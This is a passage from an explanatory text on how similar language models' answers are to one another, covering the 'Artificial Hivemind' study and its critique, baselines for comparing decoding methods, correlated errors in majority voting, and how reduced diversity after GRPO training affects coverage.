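Changing the base model is a useful test only if the new model behaves differently. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then used embeddings to measure similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

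For each prompt, they also counted how many different models had written the 50 most similar answers. The average was about eight. If each model had its own style and ideas, one model might have written all 50.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. The original study's baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

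This accounts for much of the apparent agreement, but not all of it, because pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the 50 answers came from the pool at random, the count would be about 22, so eight is well short of complete mixing.

Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. In metaphors about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of answers, and the 43 models in the original data did so in 90.2%. People have used this metaphor since antiquity. The models may be unusually repetitive, or they may reflect a habit of human writers.

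The similarity between answers from two decoding methods shows little unless it is compared with the similarity between runs of the same method. Suppose answers from best-of-N and beam search have an average similarity of 0.8. If answers from two runs of best-of-N also have an average similarity of 0.8, the measure doesn't distinguish the methods. If they have an average similarity of 0.95, the two methods do differ, even though 0.8 sounds high.

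Rewording open-ended prompts can reduce agreement, so agreement isn't always a fixed limit of the base model. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly, and the study didn't measure quality. Still, the models expressed less common ideas more often without retraining, so a search that starts from varied prompts would have more to choose from.

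### When there is one correct answer

When a problem has one correct answer, convergence can be what the user wants. If a method returns 12 on all 16 runs and the correct answer is 12, its final answers have no diversity and no errors. Majority voting depends on this kind of convergence, because it works when correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong attempts are spread across different ones.

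How much confidence to place in an answer that two methods agree on depends on how their errors are related. If each method is right 78% of the time, they fail independently, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, an answer they agree on is correct 99% of the time. If instead they fail on the same problems and choose the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, an answer they agree on is correct only 80% of the time, barely more than for either method alone.

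*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 different models on multiple-choice questions. Among the models that answered a question incorrectly, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. Decoding methods that share a base model and a reward model have even more in common than those 15 models, although free-form answers can be wrong in more ways.

In the test by Ji and colleagues mentioned earlier, the GRPO model had a duplicate rate of 83.3% over eight runs per problem. If this rate is the share of answers that repeat an earlier one, the eight runs gave about 1.3 different answers on average. Much of that repetition is desirable, because the model is right 78.5% of the time. But even if the model consistently failed on the remaining fifth of problems and all the variety occurred there, eight attempts at each would contain fewer than three different answers on average. The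 model would therefore be repeating its mistakes as well as its correct answers, which is why extra attempts help it so little.

Programming problems are different because many programs can pass the same tests. On HumanEval, GRPO's coverage stayed above the base model's until 16 attempts, whereas on MATH500 and GPQA it fell behind sooner. Karan and Du suspect that when many solutions are acceptable, it takes more attempts for lower diversity to hurt coverage. Someone who wants alternatives, perhaps to find the fastest program, would need to compare the passing programs, because coverage doesn't measure how they differ.
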